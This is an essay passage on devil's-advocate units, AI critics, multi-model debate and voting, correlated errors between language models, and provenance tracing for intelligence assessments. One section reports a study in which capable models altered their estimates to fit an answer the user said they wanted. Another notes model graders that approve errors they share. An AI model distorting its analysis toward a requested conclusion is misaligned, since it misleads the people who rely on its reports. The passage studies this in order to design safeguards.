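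In the three weeks before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit argued four times against the belief that Hamas was deterred, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a television report. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, and made the same case at two meetings. The account comes from a letter he wrote after the attack, but the dated notes should be easy to verify.

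Authentic dissent also failed, even though it reached the people who needed it. The research center IDA found that many junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm several times and were ignored. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* concludes that Israeli intelligence had no effective process for questioning assumptions, despite its devil's advocate unit.

One reason may be that readers expect such a unit to object. Suppose 10 of every 100 assessments are wrong, and the unit objects to 95% of the wrong ones and 80% of the right ones. It then objects to about 82 assessments, of which 9.5 are wrong, so an objection raises the probability of error only from 10% to about 12%. If an analyst instead objects to 40% of the wrong assessments and 5% of the right ones, 4 of her 8.5 objections concern wrong assessments, and an objection raises the probability of error to 47%. The unit catches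 many more errors, but each of its objections is much weaker evidence of one. In the extreme case of an LLM told to oppose every draft, an objection by itself leaves the probability at 10%, and readers have to judge it by its content.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a history of the unit by former insiders, identifies other difficulties. Constant criticism strains relations with the analysts, and critics sometimes miss details that the analysts know. The unit's influence depends heavily on whether the intelligence chief trusts its head. The unit is also tiny compared with the organization it reviews, and the gap widens as data accumulate. An LLM could help with that last problem because it can read far more reports than a few officers can. The historians judge the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over interpretations rather than by how often it is right, which is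 a reasonable standard for a critic but hard to measure.

### The American attempts

The 1973 war also led the CIA's director, William Colby, to ask for an automatic challenge to the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reports that Colby's staff tried out an advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974 and interviewed senior officials about making the role permanent. Most opposed it. Some said role-playing drives the advocate to increasingly extreme positions. One asked what policymakers could do with a contrary view that its own author had no basis for believing. George Carver, who oversaw the national intelligence officers, accepted that majorities are sometimes wrong but thought it rash to assume they always are.

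Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought the main purpose of devil's advocacy was to help analysts rather than to inform policymakers. He wanted a challenger who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read all the current reporting. In February 1975, Colby's staff proposed, as a compromise, that a senior officer argue the other side only for papers that were unusually important, contained controversial judgments, or would do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

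Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of the Red Cell, a group told to think unconventionally, and it was set up within days. The CIA intended its papers to provoke thought, not as authoritative assessments, so it would be unfair to judge them by how many predictions were correct. According to The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), Robert Ovelmen, whom the CIA appointed co-chief just after the attacks, received the agency's highest analytic award in 2004. The CIA evidently valued his work, but there appears to be no public record of how often the Red Cell's papers changed a decision.

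### Three designs for an AI critic

The simplest AI devil's advocate is a single critic that receives the draft and an instruction to argue against its conclusion. The critic can suggest a hypothesis that the draft omits, but it has only the draft and its training to draw on. If the draft describes the radio traffic only as "heavy", the critic can't take into account that the operators seemed to want to be overheard.

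A critic with its own retrieval first searches for evidence that would support the opposing view. If the draft predicts an attack, the critic might search for signs of a scheduled exercise and find a newspaper notice of road closures that ranked sixtieth for the original query. This design can recover evidence that the original search ranked too low, as long as that evidence is in the database.

In one form of debate, each agent defends an assigned hypothesis before a judge, who may be a person or another model. In another, the agents answer the question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, then a final vote decides the outcome.

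For the brigade, suppose the draft concludes "attack likely", mainly because of the vehicles (E1) and the forward hospital (E2). One agent defends the attack hypothesis (H2), another argues for a feint (H3), and an officer judges the debate. The agent arguing for a feint starts with the open radio traffic (E3). The agent defending the attack hypothesis replies that reservists are careless with radios, and that no army moves surgeons and blood to the front for show.

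If the agents had only the draft, the argument would stall there. With access to the reports, the second agent can trace the hospital record to the two reports that the software wrongly merged, one about empty tents near the border and one about surgeons and blood at a depot far to the rear. It quotes both. The officer can check the quotations in a minute, but she has no quick way to check the claim about reservists because the first agent cited no source for it.

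She removes E2 until someone establishes what is at the site. With the priors and likelihoods from the earlier Bayesian table, the probability of an exercise rises from 32% to 64%, while an attack falls from 25% to 7% and a feint from 43% to 29%. The leading hypothesis is now an exercise, which neither the agent arguing for an attack nor the one arguing for a feint was defending. A two-sided debate can lose a third hypothesis as easily as a summary can, so a designer should give each live hypothesis its own advocate. (Empty tents would also be evidence, since they fit a show better than preparations for casualties.) The officer now also knows to ask collectors whether any blood has left the depot.

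### When debate beats a vote

Agents that revise their answers after reading each other's cost more than agents that answer once and vote. A simple model shows what the discussion would have to achieve. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

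Debate can change this result only when the agents split two to one. Let r be the probability that a lone agent with the right answer wins over the other two, and w the probability that a lone agent with the wrong answer does. The change in accuracy is

3p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) × r − p × w]

Debate therefore beats voting only if r ÷ w is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). When p is 0.7, a lone agent has to be more than 2.3 times as persuasive when it is right as when it is wrong. When p is 0.9, it has to be more than nine times as persuasive, because most lone dissenters are then mistaken. So debate helps most on hard questions, and on questions where one agent can produce a fact that the others can check. The quotation about the empty tents would probably persuade the other agents only if it were genuine. An argument about what armies usually do might persuade them equally often whether the lone agent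 was right or wrong.

Agents may also give way simply because they are outnumbered. In the model, w and r are then both zero, so the final answer is the same as the vote and accuracy is unchanged. Before the discussion, the three agents are unanimous in 37% of cases, and in those cases they are right 93% of the time. In the other 63% they split, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. If the minority always conforms, however, every case ends in unanimity, and the reader can no longer tell which answers are 93% likely to be right and which are only 70% likely. A system that uses debate should therefore save each agent's first answer.

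Debate before a judge depends on the judge's ability to tell a sound argument from a fluent one. A model may be unreliable in this role, since one of the scorers in *DREAM* often rated deliberately flawed reports above sound ones. A human judge can also be misled by a well-written argument, but the risk is lower if the rules give weight only to claims that come with a passage she can open and read.

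### Models that lean toward the requested answer

A devil's advocate needs to argue for a conclusion without distorting the evidence. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested something close to this. Allen and Peterson gave 14 models simulated price records from 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. By design, the mergers eventually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others. The average effect across all departments was about 4.2% by the end of the period, but a competent standard analysis that averaged over the whole period would find about 2%.

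Each model could write and run code. One prompt asked it to determine the effect of mergers on prices. Another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and a third asked it to show that they did not. The data were the same each time. Allen and Peterson ran most models 30 times on each prompt and repeated the test with the hospitals relabeled as shops, which produced 2,160 responses in total.

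They measured accuracy by how far a model's estimates under the neutral prompt were from the true effects. They measured susceptibility to pressure by the relative fall in its estimates:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under the "did not" prompt) ÷ neutral estimate

If a model estimates an increase of 2% when asked neutrally and 0.5% when asked to show no increase, its compliance is 0.75. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt were often the most compliant. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all greatly reduced their estimates. Newer models tended to be both more accurate and more compliant. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can identify several defensible ways to analyze the data, and infer which answer the user wants, has more ways to reach it.

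The compliance measure may exaggerate this tradeoff. It averages across all six departments, and an accurate model's neutral estimates for the three unaffected ones should be near zero. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% then counts as much as a fall from 8% to 4%. But the best models also lost the most under pressure on a separate nine-point score for methods and results, so the pattern probably isn't just an effect of the formula. Several of the models now have successors, and the general finding matters more than the order of individual models.

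The models were pressured only by a sentence stating a goal, not by an opponent's arguments, so the test doesn't show how easily one agent would talk another out of a correct answer. It is more relevant to a devil's advocate, who receives an instruction much like "Show that hospitals did not raise prices." The models responded to that instruction by changing their estimates as well as their rhetoric. A critic told to argue for a feint might therefore raise the likelihood of a forward hospital under that hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.6 and present the new figure as analysis. The staff should let the critic choose which evidence to emphasize, but take the numbers from a run with a neutral prompt.

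Allen and Peterson propose a check that is also useful for fusion. Analysts run the same analysis with a neutral prompt, one that seeks to confirm the conclusion and one that seeks to refute it, then compare the results. If a model puts the probability of an attack at 25%, 60% and 10% under the three prompts, the reports don't constrain the answer very much.

### The Chief Skeptic

In *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell of the US Army's Command and General Staff College propose a permanent AI critic for national security leaders. Their "Chief Skeptic" would make leaders use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). It would also reject phrases such as "we feel strongly" and demand a probability instead.

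Asking for numbers has some merit because it exposes mistakes that words like "likely" hide. In the tribe experiment, analysts' probabilities added up to far more than 100%. But the proposal includes no test data, and its support comes from famous failures such as the *Challenger* disaster and the Iraq war. Woolley and McConnell claim that the Chief Skeptic would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but the right challenge is easy to write once everyone knows which assumption was wrong. A fair test would also measure how often the critic talks people out of a prevailing view that is correct.

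They also call the AI "incorruptible", which is hard to reconcile with Allen and Peterson's results. If the most capable models change their estimates when a user states a goal, a commander who wants an attack confirmed may unintentionally get only mild skepticism. Requiring proof can also favor the wrong view. In September 2023, a system that required hard data before accepting any claim might have challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred, but it might equally have rejected the warning, which rested on an argument about Hamas's view of regional politics.

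### Making objections worth reading

An assigned critic that always objects will tire its readers. Suppose a staff produce 100 judgments a week, 10 of them wrong, and need 15 minutes to consider each objection. If the critic objects to everything, the staff spend 25 hours a week on objections, and 9 out of 10 concern sound judgments. If the critic can instead answer "no serious objection", and objects to 8 of the wrong judgments and 20 of the right ones, the staff spend 7 hours and more than a quarter of the objections concern wrong judgments, but the critic misses two errors. The 1975 criteria also save time, by reserving the full procedure for judgments that are important, contested or harmful if wrong.

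Letting the critic agree also makes its objections more credible, since readers know it could have kept quiet. An agency could go further and imitate authentic dissent by giving several models the raw reports and a neutral question, without showing them the draft. If one model concluded that the brigade was feinting, and kept to that conclusion when the prompt changed, it would argue for a position that nobody had assigned it. It is debatable whether a model can hold a view as a person does, but its conclusion would at least be a response to the reports. Nemeth studied human dissenters, so readers might still discount the model's argument. An officer who independently reaches the same conclusion should present it herself.

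A persuasive critic can mislead the judge when the draft is right. This risk is lower if the draft's defender has the same model and search tools as the critic, and has the last word on factual claims. It also helps if the judge records her own probabilities before the debate. If she then moves from 25% to 60% but cannot name the evidence that changed her mind, the writing probably persuaded her.

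The remaining objection is that the critic often runs on the same model that wrote the draft. Telling the critic to oppose the draft helps with omissions, because a model that never mentioned a feint will usually write a competent case for one when told to. It helps less when the model misjudges the strength of evidence. If the model overrates the hospital as evidence of an attack, the critic will probably concede that point and attack the draft elsewhere, because it tends to make the same errors as the author. Even a critic running on a different model can repeat the author's errors if both rely on the same evidence. Reading the two original reports settled the debate over the brigade, and a critic limited to the merged record would have argued on the false assumption that surgeons were present.

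## Using different AI models as separate channels

If a critic repeats the author's errors, it can be replaced with a different model, which the CIA's plan to buy from several vendors would make easier. The second model is a separate channel only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail on different cases.

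### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.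 If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more failed together on 1,255, and on two of these, eight programs failed at once.

Keeping the programmers apart did not prevent their programs from failing on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. Some mistakes were natural. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of the two. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were very similar.

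Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one problem, and they thought voting might still improve reliability, though by less than it would if versions failed independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Part of the specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed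 the circle that passes through all three.

Switching to a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that voting is useful with coding agents. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other two programs in any group would outvote it. Voting removed the errors that only one program made, but their figures imply that nearly all the remaining failures come from groups in which at least two programs share the same fault, which affects 419 inputs.

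### What correlated channels are worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a set of correlated channels into the number of independent ones they are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of channels and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they always match. For 15 models with ρ = 0.65, the result is 15 ÷ 10.1, or about 1.5.

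| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 3 channels | 5 channels | 15 channels | Unlimited channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 | unlimited |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As the number of channels grows, the formula approaches 1 ÷ ρ. A staff with three moderately correlated models therefore gains little by adding twelve more of the same kind. It would gain much more from one channel that has a low correlation with the rest.

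The formula is exact for averages of equally accurate numerical estimates, but only a rough guide when models vote. In the earlier yes-or-no example, each of the two channels was wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and with independent errors, an answer they agreed on was right 99% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.65, both are wrong in about 7 cases out of 100, and an agreed answer is right only 93% of the time. The second channel still helps, but an officer would be wrong to treat an agreed answer as nearly certain.

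### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Measuring overall agreement instead would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if their mistakes have nothing in common.

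On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

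On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered much more than the vendor. In Kim and colleagues' regression, sharing a company raised agreement on joint errors by about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by more than 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An agency that buys the best model from each of several vendors may therefore be buying models that make similar mistakes. Part of this pattern may come from the tests, because the questions that strong models still get wrong may have an unusually tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Either would make good models look more alike than they are.

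Models derived from one another are the clearest case of a common cause. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which Kim and colleagues attribute to one being built on the other. Brand names don't always reveal such a relationship. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. So a buyer should ask each vendor which model its product started from and whether it was trained on another model's answers. If three products all adapt the same base model, the staff may have little more than one channel.

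Shared errors also matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used strong models to grade weaker ones and found that the graders overstated the weaker models' accuracy. Graders marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes, especially when grading models from their own company. If one model drafts the brigade assessment and another approves it, the approval is weak evidence that the draft is free of errors the two models share.

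They also simulated hiring, which resembles ranking intelligence reports. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models weren't necessarily wrong. But a report like the newspaper's notice of road closures could similarly rank too low in every model's list for anyone to read it.

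Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 models 529 questions that nobody can answer exactly, only estimate. Asking one model repeatedly barely helped. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. For two different models, the correlation was 0.59, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

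The repeated answers did not influence one another, but each model had its own typical error on each question, which averaging could not remove. When copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers fell by 93% but this typical error did not change. An officer who saw only the final round would see close agreement on answers that were about as wrong as before.

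Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each one. But none of the 4,928 combinations that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Errors in the answer key explain little of the correlation, because removing suspect questions changed the average shared error by only about 5%. The study's main weakness is that it used small models with extended reasoning switched off, so its figures may not apply to the models an intelligence agency would choose.

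### Evidence that models complement each other

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), in *The ORCA Benchmark*, are more optimistic about combining models. They gave 500 everyday calculations to five leading models, each from a different company. The models got between 45% and 63% right, and the correlation between any two models' right and wrong answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, depending on the pair. The researchers think this shows that the models partly complement each other. They suggest that an ensemble could be more robust than any single model, but they did not test one.

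Their correlations are lower than some of the others, but five models correlated at 0.38 are still equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones, and at 0.65 they are equivalent to 1.4. About a third of the mistakes also involved rounding or precision, and these may vary from model to model for reasons that have little to do with judgment. Deciding whether an enemy is feinting, however, requires interpretation, and models that learned about armies from much the same books and news reports may well make the same mistake.

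Herambourg and colleagues' better argument for using different models is that the models made different types of error. One tended to choose the wrong formula, while others made more arithmetic mistakes. Two models that fail on the same problem for different reasons will often give different answers, so a reader who sees both at least knows that something is wrong. The reader loses that warning if the system shows only one answer.

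### Choosing models by their errors

If shared errors limit what an ensemble can do, a designer might choose models whose errors differ. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) propose starting with the most informative single model, then repeatedly adding whichever model provides the most new information about the right answer, given the answers from the models already chosen, until the budget runs out. The designer needs past questions with known answers to estimate how much each model would add.

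Among 12 models tested on medical questions converted to yes-or-no form, errors had a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Ranking by accuracy alone picked four OpenAI models in a row. The new method picked two OpenAI models, then models from three other companies.

The improvement was small. Five models chosen this way were wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared with 17.0% for five chosen for accuracy alone. The best single model in one of the runs was wrong on 16.9%, so adding four models chosen for accuracy gained essentially nothing, and using this method instead gained about half a percentage point over the single model. Turkmen and colleagues also prove that correlated errors set a minimum error rate, however many models are combined. If every model is right 80% of the time and each pair has the average correlation in this test (0.55),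 even an unlimited number of models would be wrong about 13% of the time.

Choosing models only for their differences can backfire. Turkmen and colleagues also tried a rule that penalized models for giving similar answers. It soon added some of the weakest models available, which differed from the others partly because they were wrong more often, and its error leveled off at around 17.3%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) distinguishes how differently programs are written from whether they fail on the same inputs. Agent-written programs are useful as separate channels only if they fail on different inputs. Similarly, two assessments of the brigade in very different prose may both rest on the mistaken belief that surgeons are at the border.

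An agency would also struggle to supply the past questions. Medical exams come with thousands of marked answers, while an agency may have only a few dozen comparable cases in which it later learned what a brigade was doing. With so few cases, it could identify models that almost always fail together, but couldn't reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.65.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, argues in *Intelligence After Next* that AI is good at finding more of what analysts already know and poor at finding what they never thought to look for. It proposes "widening the net" with an ensemble of three different kinds of algorithms. Clustering groups similar documents without being told what to look for, classification sorts documents according to known examples, and word embedding represents words as numbers so that related words lie close together.

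This ensemble is meant to identify topics outside the original investigation, so anything that one technique finds can go to the analyst without a vote. For instance, clustering might group the road-closure notice with last year's exercise announcements, even though the analyst had searched only for signs of an attack. She would have to look through more irrelevant material, but she could also see useful leads that only one technique found. All three techniques would still miss a report that never entered the collection.

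### Voting or keeping the answers apart

A recent legal test shows what a vote among models can lose. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions.

| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
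| At least one model right | 98.4% |

On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help and that the group "knows" answers that no unsupervised rule can recover. The vote beat the average model by almost ten percentage points, so it would help someone who did not know which model was best. The vote also counted the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, as much as the strongest, and this lowered the result independently of any correlation between the models' errors.

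With four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions, so the 98.4% figure is almost no evidence of what the group knows. Keeping every answer also isn't enough to preserve a useful dissent, because a list of every possible reading always contains the right one but doesn't help a commander find it.

The models split on 205 of the 305 questions, and in 43 of those splits the vote was wrong although at least one model was right. A lawyer who reviewed every split would therefore look at about five for each error she could correct by siding with a minority. She would have a chance to correct 43 of the vote's 48 errors, though she would sometimes side with the wrong minority. Every model got the other five questions wrong, so reviewing the models' answers could not have corrected those errors.

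Some older systems used disagreement as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Nobody had to decide immediately which program was right, because stopping the trains was safe. The commander near the border has no safe default, because even leaving the reserve where it is could be disastrous.

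Suppose five models separately read the reports on the brigade. Three conclude that it is preparing an attack, one that it is on exercise, and one that it is feinting. A majority vote would report only the attack. A better output would give all three readings, the number of models behind each, and the passage each reading most depends on. It should not present the count as a probability. If the three models that agree share a base model, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than one model's conclusion, and the count would mislead the staff.

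The staff also need a rule for which minority readings deserve their time. A reading deserves attention if it would change where the reserve goes and cites a passage that someone can check. The model that predicts a feint might cite operators who seemed to want to be overheard. An officer could then read the original intercept or ask collectors to watch for ammunition leaving the depots. On routine questions, where a mistake does little harm and is soon corrected, a vote among the models is usually good enough, provided the system saves the separate answers in case one becomes important later.

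Someone still has to judge which minority views are right. A sixth model could do this, but if its errors are correlated with those of the majority, it will tend to make the same mistakes and agree with them. The best judge is someone with evidence that the models lacked, such as an officer who can phone the unit that took the photograph.

### Which models an agency can buy

Researchers can choose from hundreds of models, but a defense agency can use only those it can legally buy, approve for classified work and run on its own networks. These limits may exclude the models that would add the most variety. In Turkmen and colleagues' medical test, the method that accounted for shared errors chose Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as its third and fourth models, and it chose both again in a test of general knowledge. Both companies are Chinese, and an American intelligence agency is unlikely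 to trust either model with secret reports. If an agency uses only the best models from a few American companies, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the models' errors will be more alike than the number of vendors implies.

Politics can shrink the list further. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court that March. A ruling or settlement can quickly change a company's standing in either direction, so agencies should check a vendor's current status before planning around it.

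Disputes like this can remove a channel overnight, for reasons that have nothing to do with how a model's errors relate to those of its rivals. Suppose a headquarters uses one model to draft assessments and Claude to read the reports separately. If it loses access to Claude and gives the second job to the drafting model, the workflow will still produce two readings and compare them. But if both readings are "attack likely", their agreement is much weaker evidence than it was when they came from different models.

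An agency can prepare for this by testing a replacement in advance on the same past cases and recording which model produced each assessment. Contracts could also require vendors to disclose a product's base model and give notice before changing it, because an update could make two different models closely related without changing their names.

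## Separating data pipelines and tracing shared sources

Two unrelated AI models can make the same mistake if they read copies of the same report. This can happen without anyone lying, because intelligence services repeat each other's reports, use the same translation and search tools, and store their conclusions where others find them. An agency can limit the damage by recording where each piece of evidence came from, or by keeping each channel's data separate from the start.

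### How one observation becomes several

Suppose a liaison officer sees the field hospital near the border. She reports it to her own headquarters and mentions it to an allied attaché, whose service sends a summary two days later in its own words. The database now holds a report from each service, and an analyst who treats them as independent evidence counts one sighting twice.

Reports from separate sources can still share an error if they pass through the same processing step. If one translation program turns "practice casualties" into "casualties" in intercepts from two different transmitters, both will suggest a real attack. A search for duplicates won't catch this, because the intercepts have only the error in common. A shared search index can also make two analysts miss the same report, such as the notice of road closures that ranked sixtieth.

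Feedback is a third cause. An LLM summarizes the liaison officer's report, the database stores the summary, and a week later another model retrieves it as a source. The effect is easy to calculate for trackers. Suppose headquarters A knows the column's position with a standard error of 1 kilometer and sends its estimate to headquarters B, which has no sensors. B adopts the estimate and sends it back. If A treats the returned estimate as independent evidence, its claimed variance (the square of the standard error) halves on every round trip. After ten trips with no new observations of the column, A claims a standard error of about 30 meters.

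*Principles of Robot Autonomy* adds that two data streams may reuse the same map or starting estimate. An outdated map would shift both position estimates in the same direction.

### What double counting does to the brigade

In the earlier Bayesian table, the forward hospital (E2) had likelihoods of 0.1 for an exercise, 0.7 for an attack and 0.3 for a feint. If the staff multiply by these likelihoods once for each copy of the report, the probabilities change as follows.

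| Times E2 is counted | H1: exercise | H2: attack | H3: feint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Twice | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Three times | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

The second copy moves the attack from last place to first, although nobody has learned anything new. The correct rule for two reports, R1 and R2, is

P(R1 and R2 | H) = P(R1 | H) × P(R2 | R1 and H)

Once the liaison officer has reported the hospital, the attaché is about equally likely to repeat it whatever the brigade is doing. The last factor is therefore the same for all three hypotheses and cancels out.

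Multiplying by 0.7 again would be wrong even if the second report came from an independent observer, because the original calculation already took the hospital's move as a fact. Suppose instead that a source reports a hospital 90% of the time when one has moved forward and 10% of the time when none has. One report then raises the probability of an attack to 18%, and a second, independent report raises it to 24%. More reports cannot raise it above 25%, because they only confirm that the hospital has moved.

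### Tracing claims to their origins

A provenance graph has a point for every original item, processing step and claim, with arrows leading from each to whatever came from it. Software can use the graph to count evidence properly:

1. Start from each report that mentions the hospital and follow the arrows back to its origins.
2. Group the reports that have the same origin, such as the liaison officer's and the attaché's.
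3. Weigh each group once, but keep every version, because the attaché may have recorded a detail that the other report lacks.
4. List any processing step that different groups have in common, such as the translation program, and repeat that step with another tool.

Shared sources are easiest to trace in messages between machines, which have standard formats and tracking records. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a 2011 American instruction on missile warning, which newer rules may have replaced. The network sends each sensor message over both a fast link and a slower one that should survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy to arrive. If operators release one missile event under two track numbers, they must immediately cancel one of the messages. A reworded report, however, may give no clue to its origin unless someone recorded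 the source when the report arrived.

Recent research on LLMs has concentrated on connecting answers to sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) notes that most such systems link an answer to whole documents, paragraphs or sentences. Its system, built for questions about research papers, splits the papers and the answer into separate claims and matches them, which exposes unsupported claims and omissions. For the brigade, matching claims this way would distinguish "there are tents near the border" from "there are surgeons at the depot", even if one report contained both.

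A citation doesn't prove that the source influenced the answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) therefore removes one document at a time and estimates how much the answer depended on it. Copied reports could defeat this test. If the software removes the liaison officer's report, the attaché's version still supports the answer, and vice versa. Both reports would look unimportant even if the answer rested entirely on what the liaison officer saw. A better test would remove everything from the same origin together, which requires a provenance graph.

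No tool that does all of this is available to buy yet. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of provenance in LLM agents, finds that existing systems often record sources or tool calls but seldom connect them to individual claims, the agent's memory and the work of other agents. No benchmark in its catalog tests the complete chain. No published test appears to check whether LLMs count a copied report twice, either. An agency could run one cheaply by giving a model the brigade reports with and without the attaché's copy and checking whether the copy raises the model's estimate of the probability of an attack.

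### Combining estimates that may overlap

Trackers can sometimes correct for shared evidence by arithmetic. If two trackers know what they have in common, they can subtract it:

1 ÷ P = 1 ÷ P_A + 1 ÷ P_B − 1 ÷ P_C

P_A and P_B are the variances of the two estimates, P_C is the variance of the information they share, and P is the variance of the combined estimate. Suppose both headquarters start from the same drone report, with a variance of 4, and each adds a reading from its own radar, also with a variance of 4. Each estimate then has a variance of 2. Combining them as if they were independent counts the drone report twice and gives a variance of 1. Subtracting the inverse of the drone report's variance, 1/4, corrects this and gives 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4), or about 1.33, the correct variance for three separate observations.

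This works if each tracker has a record of everything it has exchanged with the other, which is possible in a network with only one route between any two members. If the network has loops, the drone report can return through a third headquarters without being recognized. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests sending the difference between each measurement and its predicted value instead of the whole estimate, because these differences overlap less.

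When nobody knows how much two estimates overlap, engineers can use covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997:

P⁻¹ = ω × P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) × P_B⁻¹

x = P × (ω × P_A⁻¹ × x_A + (1 − ω) × P_B⁻¹ × x_B)

Here x_A and x_B are the two estimates, and x is the combined one. In one dimension, P_A, P_B and P are variances, and P⁻¹ means 1 ÷ P. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually sets it to minimize P.

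Suppose A puts the column 10 kilometers east of the crossroads, B puts it 11 kilometers east, and each estimate has a variance of 1. Treating the estimates as independent gives 10.5 kilometers with a variance of 0.5. Covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 also gives 10.5 kilometers, but keeps the variance at 1. The true variance of the average is (1 + ρ) ÷ 2, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0.5 if the errors are uncorrelated and approaches 1 as they become identical, so covariance intersection allows for the worst case. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes the difference to not knowing the correlation, and gives this as a reason to measure the correlation.

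In one dimension, covariance intersection never gives a lower variance than the better of its two inputs, but it is more useful in two dimensions. If A's variance is 1 along the road and 4 across it, and B's is the reverse, the combined variance is 1.6 in each direction. That is still twice the 0.8 that independent estimates would justify. The guarantee also holds only if neither tracker understates its own variance.

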